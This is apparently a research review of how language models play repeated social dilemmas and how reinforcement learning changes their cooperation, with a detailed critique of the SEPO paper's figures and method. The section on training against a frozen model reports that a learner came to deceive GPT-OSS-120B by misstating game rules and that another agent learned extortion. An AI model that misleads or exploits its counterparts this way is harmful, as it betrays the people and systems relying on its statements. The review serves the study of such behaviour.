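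o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, defected almost every time even at 3/4. Backward induction can't explain this, because these matches have no last round to start from. Defecting is still an equilibrium, so it isn't necessarily a mistake, but it gives up the gains from cooperating with a reciprocator. A prompt can sometimes change this. In *SODE* (2026), text that emphasized the long horizon helped a reasoning model to keep cooperating with a generous partner. The same text made little difference to an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow requests without long reasoning.

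*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports that one model responded much more strongly to the expected length of a match. The researchers ran tournaments with the usual payoffs, in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. In the prompts, they gave the models this probability and told them to maximize their total score. Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

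| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation rate collapsed where theory predicts it should, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly. After each of the five phases, the tournament program replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third phase, although its average score of 2.17 points a move was only slightly below Gemini's 2.21. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and at 75% most matches lasted a single round, so the cooperation rates there mainly reflect opening moves.

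The models gave reasons for each move, and the researchers had two other language models label a 10% sample. Among the reasons these two labeled the same way, Gemini mentioned the horizon in 146 of 148 in the 75% tournament, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' reasoning about time affected their choices. This reasoning didn't always lead to the same choice. In one case GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end but still cooperated, saying this "could foster trust". In the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated about equally often whether or not it mentioned the horizon.

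Their data also account for the model's own last move, which Affonso's two percentages do not. After defecting against a cooperator, tit-for-tat cooperates again. In the 10% tournament, Gemini did so only 20% of the time and GPT-4o mini 33%. Both nearly always continued mutual cooperation and seldom cooperated after any other outcome. This pattern is closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat in the table of five-entry strategies.

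The same two models cooperated much less in Affonso's games, where Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 50.3%. The announced end may be one reason. Match length differed little, since a match with a 10% chance of ending after each round lasts about as long on average. But the opponents, prompts and mix of games also differed.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it changes only the description of the horizon. It tests Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player. Contributing is like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma because each token contributed costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but raises the group's total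 by the same amount.

The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had ten announced rounds. Smaller models contributed about the same in both. The games with an 80% chance of continuing last five rounds on average, half as long as the others, so the 32-billion-parameter model seems to have responded to whether the number of rounds was fixed, not to how many rounds to expect.

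Qwen didn't respond to the approach of the last round. Over ten rounds, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the average for every size of Qwen rose slightly. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed depth of reasoning for a familiar type of game and doesn't work backwards from the end. When the prompt in a further test added "This is the final round", the largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of five randomness settings. However, the published version of that prompt states that there will be ten rounds, then lists only two before calling the next one the last. The model may therefore not have treated that round as final, so the ordinary ten-round games are better evidence. Teo suggests that the models that defected in the last round of Affonso's games may have an ability that these smaller ones lack.

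### Why a model might cooperate in the last round

A model that cooperates when nobody can retaliate may have a settled disposition to cooperate, may have failed to reason backward from the end of the game, or may be imitating familiar text about such games. Affonso favors a disposition for the Claude models, which mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in the last round, but says the study's design can't rule out a failure to apply backward induction. The mentions of fairness are weak evidence, because a model that cooperated for another reason could give the same explanation.

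A failure to reason is plausible for the smaller Qwen models but less so for large models, since recognizing the last round takes only one step. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent that refused to contribute in round ten of a public goods game because there were "no more opportunities for future cooperation or punishment", and describes such refusals as common. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation nearly halved in round ten, so the model took at least some account of the round.

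A model can also give the right answer about the payoffs but not act on it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a group game with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, which are newer than those Affonso tested. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, everyone may lose what they have left. A fair share is 2 units per round.

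Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which helped nobody. In separate questions, several models correctly identified whether contributing or holding back would earn more on average, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Two kept contributing after the group had reached the target or could no longer reach it. Generosity can't explain contributions that helped nobody, but it could still explain last-round cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating raises the other player's score.

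The models' apparent disposition to cooperate may be a default that applies when the prompt doesn't state a goal. Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded phrases, such as "climate account" and "must", with neutral ones, and the models still contributed at zero risk. When the prompt also said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most of them contributed less. Affonso's published example prompt lists the points but doesn't tell the model to maximize its own. Cooperating in the last round isn't an error for a player who also cares about the other's score.

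Imitation is the hardest explanation to test because familiar texts recommend different things. Textbooks explain why rational players defect, while popular accounts of Axelrod's tournaments praise tit-for-tat. Even when the moves have neutral labels, a model could recognize the game from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Claude 3.5 played two versions of the same one-round game differently, which suggests that wording can trigger a ready-made response. Zheng and colleagues also told every model that it was an undergraduate taking part in a paid study, which could lead it to imitate a student. DeepSeek R1 cooperated in at most 2% of moves in their experiment and in 36.6% of moves in Affonso's. Different games, opponents and versions of the model may explain some of this gap, but a disposition that varies so much is of little use for predicting play in a new setting.

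Three tests would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | Settled disposition | Failure to reason from the end | Imitation of familiar text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask separately which last move earns more | Right answer, but the model still cooperates | Wrong answer | Right for the textbook game, less reliable for an altered one |
| Point out in round ten that the other player can't respond | Little change | More defection | Depends on the wording |
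| Change the story and the numbers but keep the incentives | Little change | Little change | Large change |

The last test has to change the game enough that a model can't just give a standard answer. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing a standard prisoner's dilemma prompt with a modified one. Raising the reward for defecting in round ten alone would also show how many points a model would give up to cooperate.

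Running games with and without an announced end shows how the announcement affects play only if researchers report the two sets of results separately. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* uses a known length of 50 rounds in some games and a 5% chance of ending in others, but doesn't report their results separately.

Such tests also need more than one match per opponent. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models in ten-round games with the usual payoffs against tit-for-tat and three other fixed strategies, running each condition 30 times.

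## What a model learns when it is rewarded only for its own score

The simplest way to train a model on the prisoner's dilemma is to reward it for its own points. What it learns depends largely on whether its partner is also learning. If the partner's strategy is fixed, successful training teaches the model the highest-scoring reply to that strategy, which may well be cooperation. When two copies of a model train against each other, they usually end up defecting in every round, although both would score more by cooperating.

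### Training against tit-for-tat

A learner facing tit-for-tat is always in one of two situations, with tit-for-tat about to either cooperate or defect. The table shows how many points the learner gains over the rest of an eight-round game by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Round | Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate | Tit-for-tat is about to defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | (does not arise) |
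| 2–6 | +1 | +2 |
| 7 | +2 | +3 |
| 8 | −2 | −1 |

Cooperation pays until the last round, so a learner that can identify round eight should arrive at the 26-point best reply.

These figures assume that the learner will play well in later rounds, which isn't true early in training. Suppose instead that it cooperates with the same probability p in every round, whatever has happened. It expects 5 − 2p points in round one and 1 + 3p − p² in each later round, for a total of

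12 + 19p − 7p².

The total rises steadily from 12 points at p = 0 to 24 at p = 1. A learner can therefore move from defection to cooperation through small improvements, but one that treats every round alike will never earn the 2 points available beyond 24.

Small programs have been able to learn optimal play against tit-for-tat since the 1990s. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested several versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move in each situation, and all of them succeeded.

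A model can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat without learning to play tit-for-tat itself. Both tit-for-tat and AlwaysCooperate earn 24 points against tit-for-tat, so the reward favors neither. If the learner sometimes defects while trying out moves, the reward favors AlwaysCooperate, because tit-for-tat defects only after the learner has defected, and the learner then does best to cooperate again at once rather than retaliate, except in round eight.

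Training against tit-for-tat alone can teach cooperation without teaching retaliation. A model that learned to cooperate for seven rounds whatever its partner did, then defect in the eighth, would get the maximum score in training but lose 1 to 36 against AlwaysDefect. To learn retaliation, a model needs some partners that keep defecting even when it cooperates.

### Why self-play leads to defection

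In self-play, the partner changes as the learner does, but the usual update ignores this. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call a player that learns this way a naive learner and write its update as

new θ₁ = θ₁ + δ · ∇V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' weights, V₁ is the first player's expected total score, and δ is the step size. The gradient ∇V₁ is taken with respect to θ₁ only, so it gives the direction in which changing θ₁ would raise V₁ fastest if θ₂ stayed the same. The second player's update is the same with the roles reversed.

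Suppose both players cooperate in 80% of rounds, regardless of earlier moves. Each averages 2.76 points a round. If only one player reduced its cooperation to 70%, its average would rise to 2.94, because defecting always earns 1 + q points more than cooperating when the partner cooperates with probability q and doesn't react to the learner's moves. Each player's update therefore reduces its cooperation. When both cooperate 70% of the time, each averages only 2.61. Neither update accounted for the other player's change, and the next updates repeat this mistake from the new policies.

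A partner that reciprocates can reverse this. Cooperating now makes such a partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, and that is worth 4 − p points to a learner that cooperates with probability p. Cooperation is the better move only if

(a − b)(4 − p) > 1 + q,

where a is how often the partner cooperates after the learner cooperates and b is how often it does so after the learner defects. This is exact for a learner that doesn't respond to history itself, facing a partner that looks back only one round, and it leaves out the last round. The table gives the required difference between a and b when both players cooperate equally often.

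| Cooperation rate of both | Gain from defecting now | Value of the partner's cooperation next round | Required difference, a − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.1 | 61 points |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 43 points |
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.9 | 28 points |

Tit-for-tat has a difference of 100 points, so it is always reciprocal enough. A merely friendly model is not, because it also cooperates with players who defect.

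Even two strongly reciprocal models may become less so during training. While both cooperate, they rarely retaliate, so training rarely reinforces retaliation. When one defects by accident, the other often scores higher by forgiving, and the update then makes retaliation less likely. If the difference between a and b falls below the required level, defection scores higher than cooperation and the decline begins.

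Once both players defect nearly all the time, training keeps them defecting. Suppose each still cooperates at random in 2% of rounds. When one cooperates, the other almost always defects, so the cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1, gets a negative advantage and becomes rarer. Both players cooperate in the same round only once in 2,500 rounds, and even then either would have earned more by defecting. If both players defect in every round of every game in a group, all the advantages are zero.

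Using one set of weights for both players doesn't solve the problem, because each player's moves still get credit only for that player's points. The calculation therefore never compares both cooperating with both defecting. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that treating the other player as part of the environment is valid if that player's strategy is fixed, but necessarily invalid if both are learning. Learning from stored games adds another problem, because those games record a partner whose strategy has since changed.

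### The collapse in small networks

The Q-learning programs that mastered tit-for-tat had much more trouble playing one another. Sandholm and Crites attribute this partly to the other program also learning, which kept changing the problem. Programs that had a longer history to work from and explored for longer did best.

Foerster and colleagues later found that naive learners with random starting policies learned to defect with high probability, even when they could calculate their gradients exactly, so noisy estimates can't explain the result. Backward induction can't explain it either, because the game was infinitely repeated, with a discount on later points, and so had no last round.

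Whether a model rewarded only for its own score learns to cooperate can depend on who it trains against. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which take in the whole history of a game, on 100-round matches. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting against each other. When half of their matches were against randomly generated strategies, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating, agents learned to cooperate with each other, though they were still rewarded only for their own points. Cooperation collapsed again if the researchers told the agents which strategy or type of player they were facing, so the mixture helped only when the agents had to infer this from their partner's moves.

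### The same collapse in language models

Language models' earlier training might make them cooperative enough to avoid this outcome. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The models played ten-round games with the usual payoffs. The prompt labeled the moves A and B and instructed the model to maximize its total points over all rounds, without mentioning the prisoner's dilemma or the number of rounds. The model had to answer with only its move, so it couldn't reason in writing first.

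Piche and colleagues used self-play and a version of GRPO adapted to games with several rounds. For each move, they added up the player's points from that round to the end of the game, multiplying by 0.9 for each round of delay. The advantage was this sum minus its average in the other games of the group, so any retaliation lowered the advantage of the move that provoked it. Against tit-for-tat, the same calculation would favor cooperation through round nine, because defecting gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 points a round later, which count as 2.7 after discounting. The method therefore gave later rounds enough weight to support cooperation with a partner that reciprocated reliably.

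Every model's average score started above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point a round and drifted down to it. Two players average 3 points each when both cooperate and 2.5 when only one does, so they can average 1 only if both defect in practically every round.

A model could start well above 1 point without any disposition to cooperate, since two players who choose between A and B at random average 2.25. The starting scores therefore don't by themselves show that the models had the cooperative priors Piche and colleagues describe. The result shows that the models' earlier training didn't prevent the collapse, but not how much cooperative behavior the reinforcement learning removed.

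The same thing happened in two negotiation games, in which players divide items worth more to one player. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before returning to it, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. In the game with messages, the trained agents honestly described their private information but still claimed every item.

Piche and colleagues tried two variations that help identify the cause. In the first, agents trained against stored earlier versions of themselves as well as the current one, which made no noticeable difference. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to teach it much about reciprocity, unlike the random strategies that Weis and colleagues used. The second variation rewarded each agent for both players' combined points. In the negotiation game with messages, these agents learned to cooperate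 fully with each other, but agents trained on their own points exploited them easily. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative move always raises the pair's combined score, by 1 point if the other player cooperates and by 3 if the other defects. The combined reward therefore removes both the temptation to defect and any reason to retaliate.

All of these models were small, and in the prisoner's dilemma they answered with a single letter. A larger model that reasons before each move might start out more reciprocal, which by the calculation above could delay or prevent the collapse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

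### Does the collapse start in the last round?

If every game lasts ten rounds, a model could learn to defect in the last round even if the prompt never states the length, because it can count the earlier moves. In round ten, only that round's points affect the advantage, so defection always comes out ahead. The threat of retaliation in round ten would then no longer deter defection in round nine, and the model would learn by trial and error to defect there, then in round eight, and so on, as backward induction predicts.

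If unraveling from a predictable last round caused the collapse, games of random length should have slowed or prevented it. Piche and colleagues report in a footnote that, for games meant to represent indefinite play with a discount, they found no difference between training on fixed and random lengths. This suggests that unraveling isn't the main cause, which agrees with the collapse Foerster and colleagues found in a game with no end.

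The footnote is much weaker evidence that fixed-length training doesn't teach last-round defection. If two players defect in every round, nobody can tell whether they would treat round ten differently. Last-round defection could be visible only in agents that still cooperate, such as those the same researchers trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes the partner's learning into account. Even there, it would be easy to miss in an average score, because two players who cooperate for nine rounds and both defect in the tenth average 2.8 points a round instead of 3.

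Cooperation rates for each round would settle the question. Last-round defection should also be easier to learn if the prompt numbers the rounds, because the model then doesn't have to count them. So the finding may not carry over to an eight-round game whose prompts number the rounds.

### Training against a frozen model

A frozen model's weights don't change while another model trains against it. The learner's assumption that its partner is fixed is therefore correct, and training can find any behavior the partner fails to punish.

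The response rates Affonso measured give a rough idea of what this would mean in the prisoner's dilemma. If a frozen model responds only to the learner's last move, the learner again faces two situations, and its best long-run plan is to always cooperate, always defect or alternate. The table shows the average points per round for each plan, ignoring the end of the game.

| Frozen partner | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
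| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.78 | 1.18 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 2.02 | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.52 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 1.89 | 1.12 |

By this estimate, a learner given the same reward would learn to cooperate with Opus 4.6, alternate against GPT-4o Mini and defect against the other two. The rates are averages over ten different games and don't account for the models' own previous moves, so the close results could easily change.

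A frozen partner that adapts within a match can be exploited in another way. Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against random strategies until it could identify its opponent during a match and switch to the best reply. They then froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation through extortion. It played so that the frozen agent's best reply was to cooperate, while taking the larger share of the points itself.

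The evidence with language models comes from a negotiation game, not the prisoner's dilemma. Piche and colleagues designed the game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. If they claim more than ten together, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims. The pair earns 100 points if the player with the winning hand gets all the coins, but only 55 if both claim everything.

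In the revised version of their paper, Piche and colleagues trained a learner to maximize its own points against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The learner learned to gain points by misleading its partner, sometimes misstating which hand beats which so that it appeared to hold the winning one. GPT-OSS-120B accepted both the claim and the proposed division. An earlier run against GPT-5 nano had produced the same kind of deception after about 150 training steps, but the researchers could afford only one run with that model.

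Both frozen models ran at low reasoning effort. In the exchange that Piche and colleagues examined, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the message was false. More reasoning might have been enough to catch an error about the rules of rock, paper, scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma with no messages, a learner can't mislead its partner this way and can profit only from how the partner responds to its moves. Trust-and-Split does resemble that game in revealing each round's play before the next round begins. Players see both hands and both proposals, so a partner that reciprocated could have stopped giving up its coins after the first deception.

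## The eight-round experiment: training with penalties for being exploited

A model trained only on its own score can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat without learning to retaliate, and two such models training together usually end up defecting. Arumugam and colleagues change the reward with Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization (SEPO), which trains a model against fixed programs and deducts points when adversaries exploit it. They applied SEPO to two small open models, Google's Gemma 4 E4B-it and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-4B, in five games, including the eight-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs.

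### The objective and the opponents

For the prisoner's dilemma, SEPO tries to maximize

J = u − 2.4e − 1.0c − 1.8x.

Here u is the model's average payoff per round, e is its exploit score, c is the risk of collusion, and x is an "externality", meaning harm to others, which the researchers define separately for each game. They also report J as a model's safety score.

Three pools of opponents supply the first three terms.

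| Pool | Opponents | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger, "Mixed" | u |
| Exploit | AlwaysDefect, AltD | e |
| Collusive | AlwaysCooperate | c |

The exploit score has the largest weight. Cooperating in one round per match against AlwaysDefect adds 0.625 to e, which lowers J by 1.5 points, half of what a player earns per round from mutual cooperation.

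The paper is inconsistent about what the model should converge to. Its main table marks tit-for-tat as the game's Nash equilibrium. An appendix gives mutual defection as the subgame-perfect equilibrium and calls tit-for-tat the cooperative benchmark. A footnote calls tit-for-tat the behavioral equilibrium, although experienced human players don't settle on it. The appendix is right about the theory when players know the number of rounds. Movement toward tit-for-tat in this game shows that a model is becoming more reciprocal, but not that SEPO leads models to an equilibrium.

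Each training example contains the full history of the match, so a model could learn to recognize round eight even if its prompt doesn't include the total number of rounds.

### Learning from demonstrations

The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Arumugam and colleagues had programs play 200 matches against each of five opponents, producing one example per round, or 8,000 in total. At the start of each match, the simulator drew one strategy and used it throughout.

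| Demonstrated strategy | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 33% |
| AlwaysDefect | 27% |
| Grim trigger | 22% |
| Random | 8% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 5% |
| AlwaysCooperate | 5% |

The researchers describe this mixture as biased toward equilibrium strategies. It still contains two opposite ways of treating a cooperative partner, because over a quarter of the matches show a player who defects regardless of what the partner does. In round one, a model has no history from which to infer the strategy being demonstrated, so it can learn at most the odds of each opening move, and a perfect imitator would cooperate 69% of the time.

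Against AlwaysDefect, the same imitator would cooperate in about 1.4 rounds per match. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each cooperate in one round, the random player in four on average, and AlwaysCooperate in all eight. Weighting the strategies by their shares gives an exploit score of about 0.85, assuming that generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in ten. This makes the demonstrations only slightly easier to exploit than tit-for-tat. None of the strategies treats round eight differently, so imitation alone wouldn't teach last-round defection.

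The second stage is GRPO with J as the reward. It runs for 100 steps, with four attempts per opponent at each step. Gemma had a separate run for the prisoner's dilemma, but Qwen trained on several games together, so training on the other games may have affected its results here.

### What happened to the scores

Arumugam and colleagues tested each version of the models in 20 matches per opponent. Their results table gives these figures for the prisoner's dilemma:

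| Model | Payoff per round | Exploit score | Externality | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, base | 1.641 | 5.000 | 0.146 | −13.109 |
| Qwen, after SFT | 1.773 | 3.125 | 0.278 | −7.894 |
| Qwen, after SEPO | 2.379 | 1.250 | 0.261 | −1.847 |
| Gemma, base | 2.741 | 0.703 | 0.155 | +0.761 |
| Gemma, after SFT | 2.719 | 0.828 | 0.153 | +0.455 |
| Gemma, after SEPO | 2.745 | 0.703 | 0.159 | +0.772 |

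If Qwen's exploit scores measure the gap against AlwaysDefect, each round of cooperation would widen that gap by 0.625. The base model would then have cooperated in all eight rounds, the SFT model in five and the final model in two. Perfect tit-for-tat would cooperate only in the first. These counts are inferred from the scores, since the paper doesn't report the moves.

Tit-for-two-tats would also be exploited in exactly two rounds per match. But an average of two could equally come from a model that plays tit-for-tat in six of every seven matches and cooperates in every round of the other.

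All three averages are whole numbers of rounds, which is odd. Qwen chose its moves with some randomness, at a test temperature of 0.8, so its average over 20 matches would seldom be a whole number. It may have made nearly the same moves in every match.

One possible reason is the length limit on replies. The Qwen models think before answering by default, according to Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops them. The limit in the tests was 256 tokens, and in one of the study's negotiation games Qwen wrote more than 1,000 before choosing a move. If the limit cut off its reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma too, the program would have picked whichever legal move the model gave the higher probability, and that could have been COOPERATE every time. However, at most 9% of replies were reported as unreadable, which counts against this explanation.

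### Qwen's payoff doesn't fit simple over-cooperation

If the base model always cooperated, it should have scored 3 points a round against three of the four training opponents, which never defect first. Even if the fourth, Mixed, defected every time, the average would be 2.25. The base model's actual payoff was 1.641.

The base model apparently cooperated with a player who always defects but failed to sustain cooperation with players who reciprocate. Llama 3.3 70B showed a milder version of this pattern in Affonso's games, where it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. A more mundane explanation is that the payoff column includes matches against the adversaries or comes from different tests than the exploit column.

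The safety scores contain a further hint. The table below recalculates them without the collusion term, which the paper's results table omits.

| Model | u − 2.4e − 1.8x | Reported safety | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, base | −10.62 | −13.11 | −2.49 |
| Qwen, after SFT | −6.23 | −7.89 | −1.67 |
| Qwen, after SEPO | −1.09 | −1.85 | −0.76 |
| Gemma, base | 0.77 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, after SFT | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
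| Gemma, after SEPO | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

If the formula is right, the differences are the collusion penalties. Gemma's penalty was almost zero, while Qwen's was large at first and shrank after each stage. Since AlwaysCooperate is the only opponent in the collusive pool, the two models probably treated a steady cooperator differently. That would fit Qwen's low payoff against reciprocating partners, but the models' moves would be much better evidence.

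### Gemma may have started at tit-for-tat's level

The results table lists Gemma's exploit scores as 0.703, 0.828 and 0.703, but the accompanying text and an appendix table give 0.625 at every stage. Arumugam and colleagues take the lack of change as a sign that Gemma doesn't converge toward tit-for-tat.

The number is evidence against this, because it is exactly tit-for-tat's score against AlwaysDefect. If it is correct, Gemma was already as hard to exploit as tit-for-tat before any training. It could have improved only by sometimes defecting in round one, which would have made it less like tit-for-tat.

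The figures in the table are also close to this. They fit an average over 40 matches, 20 against each of the two adversaries, in which every round given away adds 1/64 to the score. By that count, Gemma gave away a net 45 rounds before training, 53 after SFT and 45 again after SEPO, compared with 40 for a player who gives away one per match. The increase after SFT is eight rounds out of 320.

Qwen's score of 5.000 doesn't fit the same calculation unless AltD also defects throughout. Otherwise, the two models' scores must come from different tests.

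### Does the objective favor tit-for-tat?

Successful training would push a model toward the behavior that scores highest on J. The next table shows the payoff and exploit terms for an agent whose partner is tit-for-tat and whose adversary is AlwaysDefect.

| Agent | u | e | u − 2.4e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlwaysCooperate | 3.00 | 5.000 | −9.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 0.625 | 1.50 |
| AlwaysDefect | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
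| Last-round defector | 3.25 | 0.625 | 1.75 |
| Tit-for-tat that opens with defection | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

These two terms penalize AlwaysCooperate severely, so they give a model like the base Qwen a strong incentive to stop giving in, but no incentive to prefer reciprocity to constant defection. Tit-for-tat earns 1.5 points more per round than AlwaysDefect from a reciprocating partner, and it loses exactly 1.5 in its one lost round against the adversary. At any weight above 2.4, AlwaysDefect would score higher. The collusion and externality terms therefore have to separate the two strategies.

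Grim trigger partners have more to correct in the last row. With a tit-for-tat partner, a player who opens with defection and then copies its partner's previous move ends up alternating defections. It averages 2.5 points a round, a full point more than ordinary tit-for-tat, and no opponent can ever finish ahead of it. Grim trigger partners would reduce this advantage by holding the player to 1.375 points a round. Averaged over the two kinds of partner, opening with defection still scores higher, at 1.94 to 1.50.

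For comparison, the largest difference in externality between any two rows of the results table is 0.132, which changes J by 0.24 points. AlwaysDefect could well have a much higher externality than any of the tested models. But an objective meant to produce reciprocity shouldn't depend so heavily on its secondary penalties.

The outcome also depends on how e is calculated. If the calculation includes AltD and AltD opens with defection, tit-for-tat's exploit score falls to 0.3125 and its total rises to 2.25. AlwaysDefect beats AltD by 2.5 points a round. If the program counts that lead as a negative exploit score, AlwaysDefect's total rises to 4.5. If the score stops at zero, the total stays at 1.5.

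The paper's other definition of exploitability, which subtracts a fixed payoff of 3 from the adversary's, changes the ranking again. With AlwaysDefect as the only adversary, tit-for-tat would get 6.6 and AlwaysDefect 6.3. So which strategy earns the higher reward could depend on the definition used in training.

### Which moves get the blame

A penalty can change a model's behavior only if training assigns it to the moves that caused it. In GRPO, a penalty that is the same for every attempt in the group cancels out, even when the attempts are compared one round at a time. If each attempt loses 1.5 points in round four, the average for that round also falls by 1.5, so every advantage stays the same.

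Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this problem in an appendix. They address it by sampling opponents separately for each attempt, so that the exploit penalty differs within the group.

To teach retaliation, the penalty has to vary, and the program has to apply it to the moves the model made against AlwaysDefect. Suppose the model cooperates with tit-for-tat in all eight rounds of two attempts. In separate matches against AlwaysDefect, it gives away four rounds in the first attempt and one in the second. If the program applies the penalties for those rounds to the tit-for-tat matches, it discourages one set of moves and encourages an identical set. Over many attempts, these effects cancel out and leave only noise.

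A more serious problem is that the printed algorithm compares each round's reward with what the other attempts earned in that same round, without adding the rewards from later rounds. In one example, three of four attempts against tit-for-tat cooperate throughout, and the fourth defects only in round four.

| Rewards compared | The attempt with a defection | Each of the others | Advantage for the attempt with a defection |
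| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 4 only | 5 | 3 | +1.73 |
| Round 5 only | 0 | 3 | −1.73 |
| Rounds 4 to 8 together | 14 | 15 | −1.73 |

If the program scored each move only by that round's reward, it would reinforce the model's defection in round four. Tit-for-tat retaliates in round five, so the program would then penalize the cooperative move the model made to restore cooperation. Adding up the rewards from round four to the end instead attributes the loss from retaliation to the defection that caused it.

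*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes two versions, neither of which has this problem. One gives every part of an answer the same advantage, based on the total reward. The other scores individual steps and gives each part of the answer an advantage equal to the sum of the normalized rewards from the steps that follow. *SocialRL* (2026), which applies GRPO to multi-turn conversations, also sums future rewards, but discounts them.

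Comparing by round also mixes different situations. In round five of the example, three attempts face a partner who is about to cooperate and one faces a partner who is about to defect. That attempt can earn at most 1 point, so it gets a negative advantage whichever move it makes.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) proposes a method that avoids this problem. The method groups actions that the model took in the same state during different attempts, compares their discounted future rewards, and adds the result to the usual comparison of whole attempts. On a set of simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary GRPO. Those tasks have no opponent who retaliates, but the same method could compare cooperation with defection in states where tit-for-tat is about to cooperate.

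Arumugam and colleagues defend their per-round comparison with an experiment. When they compared whole matches instead, the exploit score stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02, the same as for the untrained model. With per-round comparison it was 0.312 ± 0.011 by step 35. The difference of 0.018 is smaller than the uncertainty in the whole-match score. There may also have been little room for improvement, because tit-for-tat would score 0.3125 if AltD opens with defection.

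They add that when a model plays almost the same way every time, GRPO has nothing to compare at the level of whole matches. That is true, but comparing four identical matches round by round would also show no differences.

The experiment doesn't test the abstract's claim that the exploit penalty must be computed separately for each attempt. Testing it would require keeping the per-round comparison and changing only whether the attempts share a penalty.

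The printed formula may not match the program that produced the results. The code would settle this, but the paper is unclear about whether the code is available. The abstract links to a repository, while a later statement says the code will be released upon publication.

### Other conflicts in the paper

Several more figures disagree with one another.

| Subject | One version | Another version |
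| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma's safety, base and SFT | +0.761 and +0.455 | −0.297 and −0.048 |
| Exploit score before training | 0.33 in the normalization experiment | 0.625 or 0.703 for Gemma, 5.000 for Qwen |
| SFT examples for the three-game dataset | 31,988 | About 24,000, adding up the games |
| Hardware | One 24 GB graphics card | Two 46 GB cards, with SEPO using 30–35 GB |

The first row matters most because it reverses a conclusion. According to the text, SFT makes Gemma safer and every version has a negative safety score, but in the table SFT makes it less safe and every version has a positive score. The table is more believable because its safety scores follow from its other columns. Combining the text's exploit score of 0.625 with the table's payoff and externality would give the base model a safety score of about +0.96, not the text's −0.297. The text may describe an earlier set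 of tests.

The training settings don't match their description either. Arumugam and colleagues write that they followed the defaults of *DeepSeekMath*, except that they adjusted the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Setting | *DeepSeekMath* | Eight-round study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts compared | 64 per question | 4 per opponent |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Penalty for moving away from the reference model | 0.04 | 0.1 |

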